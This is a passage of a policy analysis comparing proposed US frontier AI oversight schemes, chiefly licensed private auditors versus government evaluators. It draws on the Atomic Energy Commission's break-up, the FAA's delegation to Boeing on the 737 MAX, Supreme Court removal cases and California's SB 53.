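Trahan's revised bill shares a name with H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced with Trahan and other members of both parties on July 23. The July bill would have replaced differing state rules with uniform national standards, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. The November revision would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, a Republican, hasn't formally joined it.

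H.R. 9925 grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft would move CAISI out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing auditors. It would also give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and the power to charge fees, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

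Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain a licensed auditor, Cybersecurity Dive reported, but they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, as Transformer noted. A developer that failed to report a hazard the auditor found would face a $1 million penalty, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the rule covers, so one fine wouldn't deter many of them. Losing the auditor, or having to tell the public why it left, might worry them more.

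The July bill kept the licensed auditors but put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of supervising the system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions, yet requires the under secretary to write all the required regulations within 180 days. Hiring could take longer than that, since most positions at Homeland Security's cyber and infrastructure directorate were still empty after a year. An under secretary could borrow CAISI's staff of about 30 to meet the deadline, but they can't write rules for a new industry and keep testing models at the same time.

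The July bill improved on the draft in some ways. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, it cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. It also required GAO to report every year on whether the private auditors remained independent of the AI industry. But Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees had no way to report violations. That is a serious gap in an audit-based system, because an employee may know about a test result that the company never showed its auditor.

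### The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission

All three current bills would keep the regulator in the department that promotes American AI. Nuclear power once had a similar problem, because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both encouraged companies to build reactors and decided whether the reactors were safe. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. A new research agency took over its laboratories and weapons programme, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspections.

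The AEC had given safety too little attention. Between 1965 and 1970 its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. Tests in Idaho then raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach the core of an overheating reactor. At public hearings in 1972, scientists from the AEC's own laboratories said they lacked confidence in the safety rules the agency was defending. The division that controlled their research funding was more interested in developing a new kind of reactor.

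Splitting the AEC doesn't appear to have caused the large staff losses that followed the Agriculture Department's move to Kansas City. The AEC's regulatory staff had worked under their own director since 1961 and moved to the NRC largely as a group. The new agency opened in January 1975, about three months after President Ford signed the law. Research was harder to divide because the laboratories went to the other agency, so Congress gave the NRC a research office that could commission work from them.

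An AI regulator could start nearly as quickly if it took CAISI's whole team. But CAISI's testers also help write standards, and some of that work depends on colleagues elsewhere in NIST. The law would need to let the regulator keep using NIST's experts, as the NRC kept using the laboratories.

It is less clear that the split made reactors safer. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but the NRC hadn't made sure that other operators learned from it. Moving the whole team to the NRC had preserved its habits as well as its skills. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived there.

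Carrigan found that agencies combining regulation with other work scored worse than the rest, which is a reason to separate promotion from regulation. But that separation can weaken. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to give weight to the benefits of nuclear power. The next month he dismissed one of its commissioners.

### What the FAA handed to Boeing

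Licensed AI auditors would do checks that a government might otherwise do itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated checks in this way for decades. It lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it could never hire enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft.

In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The agency approved the aircraft as a whole and decided how much training its pilots would need. Boeing employees acting for the FAA approved many of the details, including much of the work on MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. When the sensor it was using failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

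The FAA had lost track of what it was approving. In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key FAA engineers and the officials who set the training requirements later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they hadn't known. Boeing had also persuaded the training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

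A panel of aviation regulators from several countries concluded in 2019 that the FAA had too few specialists on the project and understood MCAS too poorly to judge Boeing's work independently. The agency had engineers who could assess a sensor or a piece of software, but it was short of people who could work out what would happen when a sensor failed, the software reacted and surprised pilots had seconds to respond.

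Staffing and pressure were both part of the problem. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised roughly 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated powers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they saw potential for undue pressure. Boeing also had a strong reason to describe MCAS as a minor change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training.

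More expertise at the FAA might not have prevented the second crash. After the first one, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

Delegation can work, though. No passenger died in an accident on a major US airline between February 2009 and April 2018, while the FAA was delegating a great deal of work. Congress kept the system after the MAX crashes but tightened it. A 2020 law required the FAA to approve each company employee who would act on its behalf and banned managers from interfering with those employees.

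Unlike in the Boeing arrangement, auditors under the AI bills would work for organisations separate from the developer. A developer couldn't demote an auditor who brought bad news, but it might be able to hire a different one the next year. The shortage of government expertise could be just as bad as it was with Boeing. An official who has never tested a frontier model would struggle to notice that an auditor had forgotten to give the model enough computing power, or had accepted a developer's assurance that a late change was minor.

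### Can Congress protect a regulator from the president?

Congress designed many regulators as commissions whose members serve fixed terms, and such a commission might seem better suited to overseeing AI than a cabinet department. In the 1935 case *Humphrey's Executor*, the Supreme Court ruled that President Roosevelt couldn't dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy disagreements, because the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

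The Court has since narrowed that protection. In 2020 it ruled that Congress couldn't protect the single director of the consumer finance agency from dismissal, and in 2021 it applied the same reasoning to the agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In May 2025 it let Trump remove members of two labour boards while their lawsuits continued, although it suggested the Federal Reserve was a special case.

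Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC in March 2025 without citing any of the reasons for removal listed in the law. That September, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect and agreed to decide whether such protections against removal were constitutional and whether to overrule its 1935 ruling in *Humphrey's Executor*. When the justices heard the case in December, most sounded ready to side with the president.

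Anyone designing an AI regulator should therefore assume that a president can dismiss its leaders. The FTC already works closely with the White House. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on Trump's SI Force, and a February 2025 executive order required the FTC and most other independent commissions to submit major regulations for White House review.

Congress can still make interference harder to hide. It could require the regulator to publish a summary of every test by a fixed date, and the commerce secretary to give written reasons for overruling the regulator. Funding the regulator through developer fees could protect it from some budget pressure, though Congress usually still has to approve the spending. These measures wouldn't stop a president from dismissing an official, but the president would still have to deal with the published findings.

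A commission would also be slower, because several members have to agree on a decision and each vacancy can delay it. After Three Mile Island, the president's investigators recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single head. President Carter kept the commission but gave its chairman more power in an emergency. If the Court no longer lets Congress protect commissioners from removal, an AI commission would have little of the independence that might have justified the delay.

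### How a licensed auditor would work

Under the plans for verification organisations, an auditor would first show the government that it was competent and independent enough for a licence. A developer would then hire the auditor and give it access to people, documents and models. The auditor would assess whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer was following it. It would report its findings to the regulator, which could revoke the licences of auditors that did poor work.

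In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King supports the July bill because it does this without writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, argues that competing auditors would keep improving their methods. That is plausible, since an auditor can drop a test the day it stops working, while an agency may need months to change a regulation.

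Competition could also produce lenient audits. Suppose five large developers share four auditors. An auditor with two clients would lose half its income if one left. It might still write an honest report, but its managers would have a good reason to soften the wording.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses and pays its auditor. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of the auditors' measurements. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced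 their pollution.

The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to measure than the chance of an AI catastrophe. But AI regulators could copy all the changes. The Great American AI Act draft would let CAISI charge fees, and five developers could cover a $100 million budget by paying $20 million each. The regulator could use some of that money to pay auditors and assign one to each developer.

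The government wouldn't need to repeat every audit. If it repeated one in five at random, an auditor who cut corners on six audits would have a 74% chance of having at least one of them repeated (1 − 0.8⁶). This only works if the people repeating the audits are good enough to find the mistakes.

Financial auditing shows why someone has to inspect the auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund the board, and it isn't bound by civil-service pay scales. Its staff found that in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks riskier audits to inspect, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Even so, these auditors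 were licensed professionals in an established field, while AI auditors would have far less experience and no settled standards.

### What California has learned

California's SB 53, the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, doesn't require audits. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required third-party audits and created a Board of Frontier Models, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill. In September 2025 he signed the milder SB 53, from which legislators had removed a requirement for yearly audits starting in 2030.

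SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, disclose how much they used outside evaluators, and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Employees who report serious dangers have some protection from retaliation.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. It calls SB 53 an important first step but says California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents. Verification is therefore the less developed part of the approach. California has shown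 that a state can make companies disclose more without employing a large team of testers, but not yet that it can tell whether the disclosures are true.

The Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and receiving a report about an AI model is much easier than investigating what it describes. Singer and colleagues list one of their co-writers as now working at the office, so it has recruited at least one specialist. Another co-writer has joined Anthropic, and an adviser on their paper has joined OpenAI. These moves show how hard it would be to staff several auditing firms with experts who have never worked for a developer and never will, though they don't make the paper's advice wrong.

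More evidence should come soon. From 2027, the state must publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, with the companies' names removed. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so researchers will be able to compare the three states. Congress would have lost some of this evidence if it had overridden these laws in July.

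### Private auditors or government evaluators?

Like a contractor-run laboratory, private auditors could pay more than the civil service and hire faster. They could also grow when developers release more models, without waiting for Congress. Several companies and non-profits already test frontier models, and they should get more work from the White House accord, which requires six companies to hire external auditors by December 31. Licensing would at least let the government set minimum standards for a market that is growing anyway.

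But private auditors wouldn't create many new experts in the first year or two. They would probably recruit some of their staff from CAISI, which would leave the government less able to check the auditors' work.

The argument from scale is also weaker for AI than for aviation. The FAA has to oversee thousands of designs and changes, while only a few companies build frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues, in response to a proposal that relied on newly created private assessors, that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent because there are only roughly five frontier developers. If each developer needed ten resident evaluators, the government would have to employ 50, which is more than CAISI has now but well within the size that the Federation of American Scientists proposed for it.

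The same analysis warns against creating a legal duty without the staff to carry it out. Under the proposal it examined, CAISI would have to test every frontier model before release, but a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, models would be released before it had finished testing them. Requiring developers to wait for late tests, however, could delay safe models for months.

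Government evaluators have a clear advantage when tests involve classified information, because they can work with the NSA and the weapons laboratories. Some private auditors could get clearances too, but each extra organisation that holds nuclear secrets is another target for spies. Developers also worry about their own secrets, and the Washington Examiner quoted an objection that audits could put trade secrets at risk. Federal employees can go to prison for revealing trade secrets they learn at work, though using government evaluators doesn't remove the risk.

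Government officials are also easier to hold to account than private auditors. Congress can call an official to testify, and GAO and an inspector general can examine an agency's records. A private auditor owes the public only what the law or its licence requires. But officials, too, can be too close to the industry, especially if they work in a developer's offices every day. The NRC has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s and normally moves them after at most seven years. AI evaluators would probably need to move more often, because there are so few developers and each could offer an evaluator a much better-paid job.

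The work could be divided by these strengths. Private auditors could check whether a developer had followed its own framework, kept proper records and fixed the problems it promised to fix. Government evaluators could test for dangers that involve classified information and repeat a random share of the private audits. A named official would decide whether to block a release, because a company that loses millions of dollars from a delay should be able to challenge the decision in court, and voters should know who made it.
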